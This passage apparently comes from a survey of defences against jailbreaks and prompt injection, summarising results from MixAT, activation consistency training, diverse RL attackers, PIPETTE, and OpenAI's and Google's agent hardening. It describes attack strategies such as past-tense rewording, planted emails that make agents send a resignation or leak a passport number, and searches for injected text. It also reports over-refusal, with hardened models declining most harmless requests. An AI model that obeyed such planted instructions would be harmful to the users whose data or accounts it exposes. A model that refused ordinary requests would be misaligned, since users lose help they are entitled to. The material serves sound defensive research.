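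Tamber and colleagues also tested their reward models against exploits that nobody had designed. Developers train a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model, and the chatbot can learn to exploit weaknesses in the scoring instead of giving better answers. A chatbot with 8 billion parameters drifted less from its original behaviour when trained with a hardened reward model than with an ordinary one. In one comparison, another language model preferred answers from the chatbot trained with the hardened model in 46.1% of cases, and answers from the chatbot trained with the ordinary model in 39.9%. This is modest but useful evidence that hardening can help against exploits absent from the training attacks.

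### Rewritten requests and embedding changes together

*MixAT* also tested its combination of rewritten requests and embedding changes on chatbots larger than Zephyr-7B, again with 40 harmful requests. The training data contained only one kind of rewriting, based on persuasion strategies. In the table, PAIR and TAP are rewriting attacks that were absent from training and revise a prompt based on the target's answers. GCG differs more from the training attacks because it adds an optimised string. The last column shows the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

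| Model | Training | Persuasion rewriting | TAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Original | 45% | 47.5% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama3-8B | Rewritten requests | 2.5% | 15% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70% | 84.4% |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 57.5% | 75% | 82.5% | 70% | 100% | 99.2% |
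| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewritten requests | 10% | 27.5% | 50% | 67.5% | 85% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 0% | 5% | 7.5% | 5% | 15% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 60% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Rewritten requests | 35% | 80% | 92.5% | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

The "at least one" column also counts direct requests, attacks written by people, and another automated attack called AutoDAN.

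A customer of a hosted model could use only the rewritten requests. Training on them alone protected the two smaller models considerably against other rewriting attacks but gave almost no protection against GCG. It barely helped the largest model against PAIR or TAP, so larger models do not automatically generalise better from attacks that are easy to generate.

Adding embedding changes to training on rewritten requests greatly improved protection against every attack in the table, including GCG. On Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 25% of requests when training applied the embedding changes to the rewritten requests, and on 37.5% when it alternated between rewritten requests and embedding changes.

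Some of this robustness came from refusing too much. All three MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless requests, which are meant to reveal models that refuse anything resembling a harmful question. A model that refuses more often will resist unseen attacks even if it hasn't become better at recognising harmful requests. Scores on general knowledge tests changed little, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

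### The past-tense attack

An attack that needs no optimisation can also be unseen if its strategy was absent from training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that models from 2024 often answered harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced up to 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests, without access to the target's weights.

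According to a GPT-4 judge, the share of requests that succeeded rose from 1% to 88% for GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B. A single rewording was enough for 57% of requests to GPT-4o. GCG strings optimised on another model succeeded on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, according to a stricter judge, so the model's resistance to a known and more elaborate attack was a poor guide to its resistance to rewording.

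R2D2, which was trained against GCG attacks, provides the clearest test of adversarial training. The past-tense attack succeeded on 98% of requests, compared with 23% for direct requests. The effect was smaller with a Llama-3 judge, at 56% and 21%. Requests about the future also worked often against R2D2 but less often against most of the other models.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. They trained it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They also varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data.

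| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred inexpensive examples therefore fixed the weakness for new requests that used the same strategy. However, someone had to discover the strategy first, and too many refusals in the training data also made the model refuse harmless requests. The experiment did not test whether the fix extends to other simple rewordings. The problem has persisted beyond the models of 2024, since Hu and colleagues still list past-tense and translated requests among the weaknesses of adversarially trained models in 2026.

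The past-tense attack also worked on OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering. It succeeded on 84% of requests to o1-mini and 78% to o1-preview, although many of the answers were less specific and would have been less useful to an attacker.

### Matching the response to an unaltered prompt

Activation consistency training tries to teach a model to ignore whatever an attacker has added or reworded. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tested it on five models that reason before answering. Each training example is a pair, consisting of a clean prompt and an attacked version of it. The training minimises

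$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\theta}(x_{\text{attacked}})_{\ell,t}-h_{0}(x_{\text{clean}})_{\ell,t}\big\rVert^{2}$$

*h*<sub>θ</sub> denotes the activations of the model in training, and *h*<sub>0</sub> those of the original model, which stays fixed. The sum covers every layer ℓ and the tokens *t* that both prompts share at the end, usually about six formatting tokens just before the model starts its reasoning. If the activations on these tokens match, the model should respond as it would to the clean prompt.

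Shah and colleagues compared this with output consistency training, which uses the same pairs but teaches the model to reproduce its original reasoning and answer to the clean prompt. For prompt injection, they trained both defences on 500 attacked prompts and 500 ordinary ones. They then tested each defended model with fixed attacks and with a new adaptive attacker, trained against that model with about 19,200 attempts. The table gives attack success rates on AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks. An adaptive attack counts as successful if any of eight attempts works, whereas the rate for fixed attacks is an average over attack types.

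| Model | Fixed, no defence | Fixed, activation training | Fixed, output training | Adaptive, no defence | Adaptive, activation training | Adaptive, output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 100% | 63.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 96.3% | 59.3% | 94.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 90.9% | 49.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 39.3% | 27.6% | 100% | 37.0% | 57.4% |
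| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 76.9% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 100% | 96.3% | 98.1% |

Activation training was the better defence against adaptive attacks on four of the five models, but its protection was far from complete. Gemma resisted 98% of the fixed attacks but failed almost completely against the adaptive one. Even the adaptive results may overstate the models' robustness. On GPT-OSS-20B, the trained attacker, with eight attempts per case, did slightly worse than the average fixed attack, so it had probably not found the model's main weaknesses.

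The results were better for harmful requests. After each model was trained on about 100 pairs, adaptive attacks succeeded on 0% or 1% of requests to three models, 14% of requests to Qwen3-1.7B and 33% of requests to Gemma. With output training, the rates ranged from 1% to 57%. However, these attackers trained on only about 1,800 attempts each. That was enough to succeed on at least 88% of requests to the undefended models, but breaking a hardened model may take a much longer search.

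A further experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests why activation training held up better. They replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning from the undefended model that favoured answering the harmful request. Models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with output training lost their protection. Activation training seems to make the model decide to refuse before it starts reasoning, so an attack that alters the reasoning has less effect.

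The defence against prompt injection also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 80.3% to 76.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 83.1% to 74.9% for GPT-OSS-20B.

The training objective does not refer to any particular attack strategy, but the method still needs attacked prompts. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt pairs are difficult to build and that very different attacks may require new data. The pairs stay fixed during training, so the defender needs no new attack queries as the model changes. However, a customer of a hosted model can't compare activations. Output training needs only text, but that text includes the model's full reasoning. Output training also gave less protection against most of the adaptive attacks.

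## Number of training attacks versus variety of training attacks

A developer can enlarge a training set by running the attack generator for longer. This helps little if the generator keeps producing versions of one strategy, because training on a thousand versions may fix only one weakness. Several research groups have tried to make trained attackers produce more varied attacks, and a few have measured whether the variety makes the defended model more robust.

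### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning generates each attack *x* with some probability π(*x*) and receives a reward *r*(*x*), usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training raises the average reward:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)$$

This average is highest when the attacker uses only the attacks that succeed most often. Suppose strategy A works 60% of the time and strategy B works 50% of the time. An attacker that uses each strategy half the time succeeds in 55% of attempts, and one that always uses A succeeds in 60%. Training therefore pushes the attacker to drop B, although the defender needs examples of both. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse. The target model usually stays fixed while the developer collects attacks, so A keeps working.

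*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case of many attacks with little variety. An attacker was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning against Gemma-2b-it, a small open model. Of the 1,024 prompts it then generated, 98% drew a toxic response, but the prompts were almost identical, even though the training had included a penalty for unnatural text. The prompts never worked on nine of ten other models, and worked 91% of the time on the tenth.

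### Rewards for different wording

One way to encourage variety is to give the attacker a bonus for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. Software can measure the difference by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings of the whole text, but an attacker can score well on both measures without changing its strategy.

He and colleagues describe how this happened with RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker from 2025 whose developers tried both kinds of bonus. The attacker collected the bonuses by changing capital letters and wording, or by adding irrelevant text. These comparisons also depend mostly on task-specific details such as email addresses and account numbers, so two attacks can look very different even when they override the user's instruction in the same way.

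Yin and colleagues trained their attacker, PISmith, with a bonus for unpredictable word choice. The bonus shrinks when the average success rate in a group of attempts passes a threshold, so the attacker has less incentive to explore once it finds one strategy that works.

A novelty bonus can also prevent the attacker from finding any successful attacks. When Lee and colleagues trained an attacker with such a bonus against Gemma-2b-it, none of its 1,024 prompts succeeded.

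### Sampling attacks in proportion to their reward

Lee and colleagues changed the goal of training instead of adding a bonus. Their attacker is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$\pi(x)\propto t(x)^{1/\beta}\;p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here *t*(*x*) is the toxicity score that a classifier gives the target's responses, and *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt. The constants β and γ control how much each factor counts.

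Suppose prompts A and B are equally natural and have toxicity scores of 0.6 and 0.5. With β = 1, the attacker generates A 55% of the time and B 45%. With β = 0.1, the split is 86% to 14%. With β = 0.01, A is more than 80 million times as likely as B, so the attacker has in effect collapsed again. Lee and colleagues found the same sensitivity in practice, with some settings producing varied prompts that rarely worked and others producing effective prompts with little variety.

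They therefore added another stage, in which they saved every prompt from the GFlowNet's training that was both toxic and natural enough, then trained a fresh attacker to imitate all of them equally. This stage took about two hours, after almost 42 hours of training the GFlowNet. Against Gemma-2b-it, the new attacker succeeded with 85% of its prompts, compared with 12% for the GFlowNet alone. The same prompts worked on the ten other models between 23% and 77% of the time.

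Lee and colleagues also made six copies of Gemma-2b-it and trained each to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different attacker, then tested every copy on the prompts from all six. The copy trained on the GFlowNet-derived prompts was the most robust to attacks from the other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. The other five copies remained vulnerable to the GFlowNet-derived attacks. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed.

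All six training sets were the same size, so the number of prompts cannot explain the result. But the sets differed in quality as well as variety. One set repeated nearly the same prompt, and the novelty attacker's set contained no prompt that worked. The test attacks were also static rather than adaptive.

GFlowNets can suffer from mode collapse too. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that GFlowNet training is unstable and that noisy rewards accelerate the collapse. Part of the difficulty is that the attacker must estimate the total reward of all possible prompts to turn rewards into probabilities. Stable-GFlowNet avoids this by comparing prompts in pairs, since a prompt with twice the reward of another should be twice as likely, whatever the total.

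### Varied goals and styles

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first had a language model write thousands of different goals, each with its own test of success. They then trained an attacker to pursue a given goal over several successive attempts. Each new attempt received a higher reward if it differed from the earlier ones.

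To reward changes in style and not just in subject, they found the directions in embedding space along which the goals in a batch differed, removed those directions from each attack's embedding, and compared what remained. They also penalised long attacks, because adding arbitrary text was an easy way to make an attack look different.

The table shows their results for harmful requests to GPT-4 Turbo. Both diversity scores come from comparing embeddings, and higher scores mean the attacks differ more.

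| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with an example, no further training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained with a novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained with assigned goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Trained with assigned goals and a style bonus | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The method produced attacks that were much more varied in style but somewhat less successful. Beutel and colleagues warn that the scores can be misleading. Attacks from the novelty-bonus attacker looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite its higher score. Beutel and colleagues' own attackers often ignored the assigned goal and produced whatever a general moderation filter would flag. When tested on the assigned goal, the attackers trained over several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time.

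In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) replaced the comparison of embeddings with a fixed grid of 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of attack. They trained four attackers, each responsible for some of the styles, and rewarded an attack only to the extent that it was harmful and belonged in the requested cell. The grid keeps the most harmful attack found for each cell.

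Against three open models, this method filled 96% to 98% of the cells, compared with 74% to 80% for GFlowNets. A cell counts as filled if it contains any prompt in the right category and style, whether or not the prompt is an effective attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, the toxicity scores of the stored attacks totaled 102.2, an average of 0.66 per cell on a scale from 0 to 1, while GFlowNets averaged 0.52.

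A language model assigned the styles. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the same attacks, the total for Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 102.2 to 96.2 and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. A more basic limit is that the grid is fixed, so the labelling model must put every attack into one of the 11 styles. If an attacker found a strategy outside that list, the coverage figure would not show it.

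Neither Beutel and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained a defender on their attacks. Their results show that attackers can be both varied and effective, but not how much more robust a model would become from training on those attacks.

### More successful attacks without more robustness

He and colleagues tested this for agents in *PIPETTE*. They ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 training tasks, each pairing a user's request with a planted instruction, and collected every attack that worked. They then trained agents on each collection and tested them on 40 tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo.

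The tests used three attacks absent from training. One was static, and the other two, TAP and a genetic search, could each make about 250 attempts per task. He et al. report the worst case, the highest success rate among the three.

With the Qwen3-4B model as the agent, PISmith looked like the stronger attacker but produced a less useful training set than RL-Hammer. PISmith compromised 68.75% of the training tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer compromised 33.39% and collected 4,282. After reinforcement learning on these attacks, the agent trained on PISmith's collection had a worst-case attack success rate of 47.5%, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

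That is 19 of 40 tasks against 11 of 40. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. He and colleagues made three similar comparisons, using another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and another training method, supervised learning. With PISmith's figure first, the results were 11 tasks against 10, 8 against 6, and 5 against 6. These differences are too small to favour either attacker. The experiment is good evidence that many successful attacks do not guarantee a robust agent, but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

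The 40 tasks are not a random sample either. He and colleagues chose tasks on which static attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B, to avoid wasting resource-intensive adaptive searches on tasks that were hard to attack. The success rates therefore apply to particularly vulnerable tasks.

### A dictionary of strategies

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith had applied a few strategies to more tasks. To check, they needed to count strategies regardless of wording, so they adapted a method from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that persuade a model to answer harmful requests. By their account, that study showed that a language model can break jailbreaks down into recurring strategies, and that robustness to unseen attacks depends on the variety of the training attacks as well as their number.

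The procedure for prompt injection has four steps:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and explains how it diverts the agent, leaving out details of the task. An attack that combines several strategies gets several explanations.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector.
3. An algorithm looks for a small set of vectors, the dictionary, from which it can rebuild all the explanations, using only a few dictionary entries for each.
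4. A language model names and describes each entry after reading the explanations closest to it. Entries with nearly the same description are merged into one.

The third step solves

$$\min_{D,\,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\,\Gamma\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

The columns of *X* are the explanation vectors, and the 32 columns of *D* are the dictionary entries. Γ contains the amount of each entry used in each explanation. The first term measures how badly the dictionary reproduces the explanations. The second adds up the sizes of all the numbers in Γ, so a larger α pushes more of them to zero and each explanation uses fewer entries.

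To check whether the dictionary covers a new attack, the software generates an explanation of the attack in the same way and picks the five entries that best reconstruct it. Another language model then grades how completely these entries account for the attack, from 1 to 5. He and colleagues rescale this grade to 0–1 and call it the explainability score. A score near 1 means the attack's strategy is already in the dictionary.

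The grader lists the attack's components, gives critical ones a weight of 2 and others a weight of 1, and calculates the share of the total weight that the dictionary matches. A share from 30% up to 75% earns a grade of 2, and the grade drops by one if any critical component is missing. Suppose an attack has two critical components and one minor one, and the dictionary matches one critical component and the minor one. The matched share is 3/5, or 60%, but the missing critical component lowers the grade from 2 to 1, which becomes a score of 0. The average score can therefore be low even when the dictionary partly covers many of the attacks.

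He et al. built nine dictionaries for each attacker, each time adding the successful attacks from another 25 training steps. They scored each dictionary on attacks from ChatInject, the static attack in their tests. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's scores stopped rising or drifted down after the first two dictionaries, although PISmith kept finding successful attacks.

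The score can fall without PISmith losing strategies it had already found. The dictionary has a limited number of entries, and He and colleagues suggest that repetitions of common strategies may have crowded out rare ones. The evidence for the plateau comes from a single family of test attacks. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the grader's scores against human judgement, and that they have not shown poor coverage to be the only reason for the gap in robustness.

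### Rewarding new strategies

The same score can guide the search for attacks. PIPETTE-Red, the attacker that He and colleagues developed, earns an additional reward for each attempt:

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\text{success}\times(1-\text{explainability score})$$

A successful attack with a score of 0.9 earns a reward of 0.1, and one with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacker gets no reward for nonsense.

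PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping all earlier explanations and adding those from new attacks that scored below 0.5. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one strategy outside it and repeat that forever, and if it covered only recent attacks, the attacker could eventually return to old strategies. The growing dictionary steers the search away from common strategies without retraining the target. This could help the attacker find rare ones and so reduce the missed mass.

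PIPETTE-Red's dictionaries scored about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B on the ChatInject attacks. PIPETTE-Red trained on the grader's scores, so it may have learned what that grader scores highly, but it did not train on ChatInject.

The next table shows the worst case, out of 40 tasks, for agents trained on each attacker's collection.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
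|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised learning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised learning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PIPETTE-Red's collection gave the most robust agent in every row. Some of the differences are small, but their consistency makes the result more convincing than any single row would.

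It is less clear that variety was the cause. PIPETTE-Red also compromised the most training tasks, 70.54% for Qwen3-4B, and collected the most attacks, 8,299. It worked on 12 tasks in each training step, while the other attackers worked on four. Over 250 steps, that gave it 3,000 opportunities to attack the 560 tasks, compared with 1,000 for each of the others. An experiment that gave all three attackers the same tasks and kept the same number of attacks from each would separate the effect of variety from the effect of number.

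PIPETTE-Red achieved the extra coverage without many more runs of the target agent. It made 18,000 attempts in total, compared with 16,000 for PISmith and 32,000 for RL-Hammer. It also needed additional language models to explain and grade the attacks, but these were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

Supervised learning looks better than reinforcement learning in the table partly because it made the agents less capable. After supervised learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed 15 of 97 ordinary tasks, down from 39. An agent that completes few tasks of any kind is less likely to carry out a planted one.

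### Training the agent to keep working

An agent can't defend itself simply by refusing, because the planted instruction arrives with information the agent needs for the user's task. PIPETTE-Blue, a training method designed by He and colleagues, therefore aims to preserve the agent's usefulness. It trains the agent to check two things in its reasoning before it acts: whether the material it has just retrieved contains instructions, and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request.

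PIPETTE-Blue also gives feedback on individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly where the planted instruction is, and can calculate how likely the agent would be to write each token *y* under two opposite directions:

$$s(y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid\text{told to ignore the planted instruction})}{p(y\mid\text{told to follow it})}$$

If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, the score is log 4, or about 1.4, and training makes the token more likely. A negative score makes it less likely. By contrast, with an ordinary reward for the whole task, an agent that ignores the planted instruction but stops too early gets the same zero as one that obeys it.

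With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, up from 60 before training, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 40, up from 39. The table below gives the complete system's results against the two adaptive attacks, again out of 40 tasks. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD are earlier defences that also train the model.

| Agent | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 3 | 7 |
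| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 1 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 16 | 28 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 6 | 12 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Developer's own training only | 20 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 2 | 4 |

The reductions for the two larger models are far too big to be due to chance. But PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the way the agent learns from them, so it is unclear how much the varied attacks contributed. The attacks came from a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker or a longer search might succeed more often.

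PIPETTE collects all its attacks from the original agent, as adversarial retraining does. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work and note that these rounds could run into the cold-start problem.

A defender who can only query the agent could still use much of PIPETTE-Red, but the token scores in PIPETTE-Blue also require the probabilities the agent assigns to its own words and a way to train on them.

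### Covering the prompts that lead to a harmful answer

Hu and colleagues pursue variety without a list of strategies. They distinguish two errors, limited coverage of the possible prompts and an imperfect search around each one. Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses a separate tool for each error.

For coverage, they used a diffusion language model to generate prompts that could have led to a given harmful answer, as in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts, tried them on the target model and kept the 16 whose responses were most harmful. Obtaining these 1,600 training prompts took 100,000 queries to the target and a judge's verdict on each response. During training, they also perturbed the prompts' embeddings with the method of Xhonneux and colleagues.

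Hu and colleagues prove a bound on what can go wrong if the diffusion model does not produce prompts with their true frequencies. Let *q*(*x*|*y*) be the true probability of prompt *x* given a harmful answer *y*, and *p*(*x*|*y*) the diffusion model's probability. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of |*q*(*x*|*y*) − *p*(*x*|*y*)| over all prompts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no prompts in common. If its average over harmful answers is at most ε, and the loss always lies between −*M* and *M*, then

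$$\lvert R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}\rvert\le 2M\varepsilon$$

*R*<sub>pop</sub> is the robust risk over the true prompts and *R*<sub>diff</sub> the robust risk over the diffusion model's prompts. The proof is short. For a single answer *y*, the difference between the two average losses is

$$\Big\lvert\sum_x\big[q(x|y)-p(x|y)\big]\,\ell(x,y)\Big\rvert\le M\sum_x\big\lvert q(x|y)-p(x|y)\big\rvert$$

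The right-hand side is 2*M* times the total variation distance, and averaging over answers gives the bound. With *M* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the risks differ by at most 0.2.

The bound is useful only if ε is small, and Hu and colleagues assume a value for ε instead of measuring it. Both risks lie between −*M* and *M*, so they can never differ by more than 2*M*, and the bound adds almost no information when ε is close to 1. That can happen even if two models' outputs look alike, because there are so many possible texts that the models can share few exact prompts. The bound also covers all the prompts that the diffusion model would generate, but training used only the best 16 out of every 1,000. Both risks are averages over prompts as they naturally occur, but an attacker can choose an unusual one.

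### More prompts, and better ones

Hu and colleagues increased the number of different diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 and tested Llama3-8B with new diffusion prompts. The attack success rate fell from 54% to 22%, while helpfulness on harmless requests stayed about the same.

This improvement depended on how effective the prompts were as well as how many were used. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts per behaviour instead of the 16 most effective, the attack succeeded on 61% of requests. A single effective prompt per behaviour gave better protection than 16 poor ones. But the experiment did not compare 16 varied prompts with 16 similar ones, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from variety.

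The main comparison used 100 harmful requests and five attacks. The random attack in the table tries 1,000 random alterations of each request, and the direct attack repeats the unaltered request 1,000 times. The last column is a score for answering harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training of Llama3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Random | Direct | Diffusion | At least one attack | Helpfulness |
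|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 0.660 |
| Embedding changes only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0.464 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 0.456 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 0.536 |
| Diffusion prompts and embedding changes | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 0.464 |

The complete method left 36% of requests vulnerable to at least one attack, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best defence. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 75%.

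Of the method's two halves, training on embedding changes stopped the random attack but not the diffusion attack, and training on diffusion prompts did the reverse. A customer of a hosted model could train only on the diffusion prompts, so the random attack would still succeed 88% of the time against that customer's model.

The diffusion attack succeeded on 32% of requests in this comparison but 22% in the experiment with 16 prompts. Models in that experiment had helpfulness scores of around 0.4, compared with 0.464 here, so more frequent refusals may explain part of the difference.

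The main model also became less helpful as it became more robust. Its score on harmless requests fell from 0.660 to 0.464, the same as with embedding changes alone, so the diffusion prompts did not lower it further. On Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell from 0.748 to 0.464. General knowledge scores changed little on either model.

### A test attack that resembles the training data

The large advantage over MixAT comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack. Hu and colleagues generated that attack's 1,024 test prompts with the same method as their training prompts, but for different requests. Their model was therefore the only defence tested that had trained on the kind of attack that proved hardest in the test.

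Without that attack, the table's counts for the MixAT model are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so at most 10 of the 100 requests were vulnerable to at least one of the other four attacks. For the complete method, the number is between 8 and 18, so it was probably no better than MixAT on these attacks and may have been worse. On Qwen2.5-14B the two were about equal, with 5 to 7 vulnerable requests for MixAT and 5 to 8 for the complete method.

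Hu and colleagues have a reason to consider the diffusion attack especially important. Prompts generated against Llama3-8B also worked on five other models much more often than GCG or random alterations did, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses common to many models. They were also more varied, with an average cosine similarity of 0.178 between their embeddings, the lowest of the three attacks. But the defence has shown its large gain only on new prompts from a generator used in training. The PIPETTE agents faced a harder test of variety, because neither TAP nor the genetic search had supplied any of their training attacks.

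## What developers report from deployed agents

Developers of agents that read email or browse the web must defend them against prompt injection, because a stranger's web page or calendar invitation could lead an agent to forward private messages or send money. Tool calls block gradient search, so even the developers find attacks mostly by running the agent. Several developers have published accounts of this work on publicly deployed agents.

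### OpenAI's browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that clicks and types on the user's behalf. In December 2025, OpenAI released a security update for it after an internal search uncovered a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the search, which uses an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning:

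1. While it is still reasoning, the attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the agent as if it had met the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times, before it commits to a final version.

The record matters because OpenAI was looking for attacks that steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. A pass-or-fail result comes only at the end of such a task, and early in training it is nearly always a fail. The record can show how far the agent went before it stopped following the attack. OpenAI's attacker also has an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

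Long tasks also make each trial take more compute. If a search runs 2,000 trials of 100 steps each, the agent takes 200,000 steps, and the attacker's own reasoning adds more compute.

OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. By the time of the announcement, it had released one of these versions to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses the recorded runs to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other safeguards. If it observes real attackers using a new technique, it can imitate that technique in the same loop.

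The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. These discoveries are useful, but OpenAI does not report the attack success rate before or after training, the number of attacks or strategies, or the amount of computation used. It is therefore unclear whether the new agent resists nearly all of the attacks or only a few more than the old one. OpenAI expects to continue this work for years and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

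Some security researchers doubt that the approach addresses the cause of the problem. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, who argues that automated searches catch obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". Eriksen wants much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. The resignation example was not an obvious failure, but the rest of his objection holds, because training on discovered attacks makes an agent less likely to obey a stranger's text without removing its ability to do so.

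### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the measurements that OpenAI left out. In these tests at Google DeepMind, the conversation contains a private detail, such as a passport number, and an attacker plants text meant to make the model send that detail out through an email or calendar tool. Because the attacker knows neither the detail nor the conversation, the same text has to work in many conversations, so each step of the search for an attack queries the model on a batch of 25 to 50 conversations.

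Shi and colleagues used three main searches. TAP, one of the rewriting attacks in the earlier experiments, uses only the model's output. Because that output either contains the right tool call or doesn't, they gave TAP a finer signal by counting the edits needed to turn the output into the desired call. In the actor-critic search, one model proposes texts and another suggests improvements. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that help. The actor-critic and beam searches both use the probability of the desired call, so they need scores but no gradients. The researchers did not pursue GCG because beam search was more efficient in preliminary tests. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences, a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

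To train Gemini 2.5, its developers gave another language model successful attacks from these searches as examples, and it produced many thousands of new ones. For each new attack, they generated a safe response by adding a warning to the prompt, and kept only responses that ignored the planted text and completed the user's task. They fine-tuned Gemini on these responses and also used reinforcement learning. The generated attacks varied in writing style and scenario, but not necessarily in strategy.

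The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows how often new searches against each model obtained a passport number. The numbers in brackets are the queries needed to find the best text.

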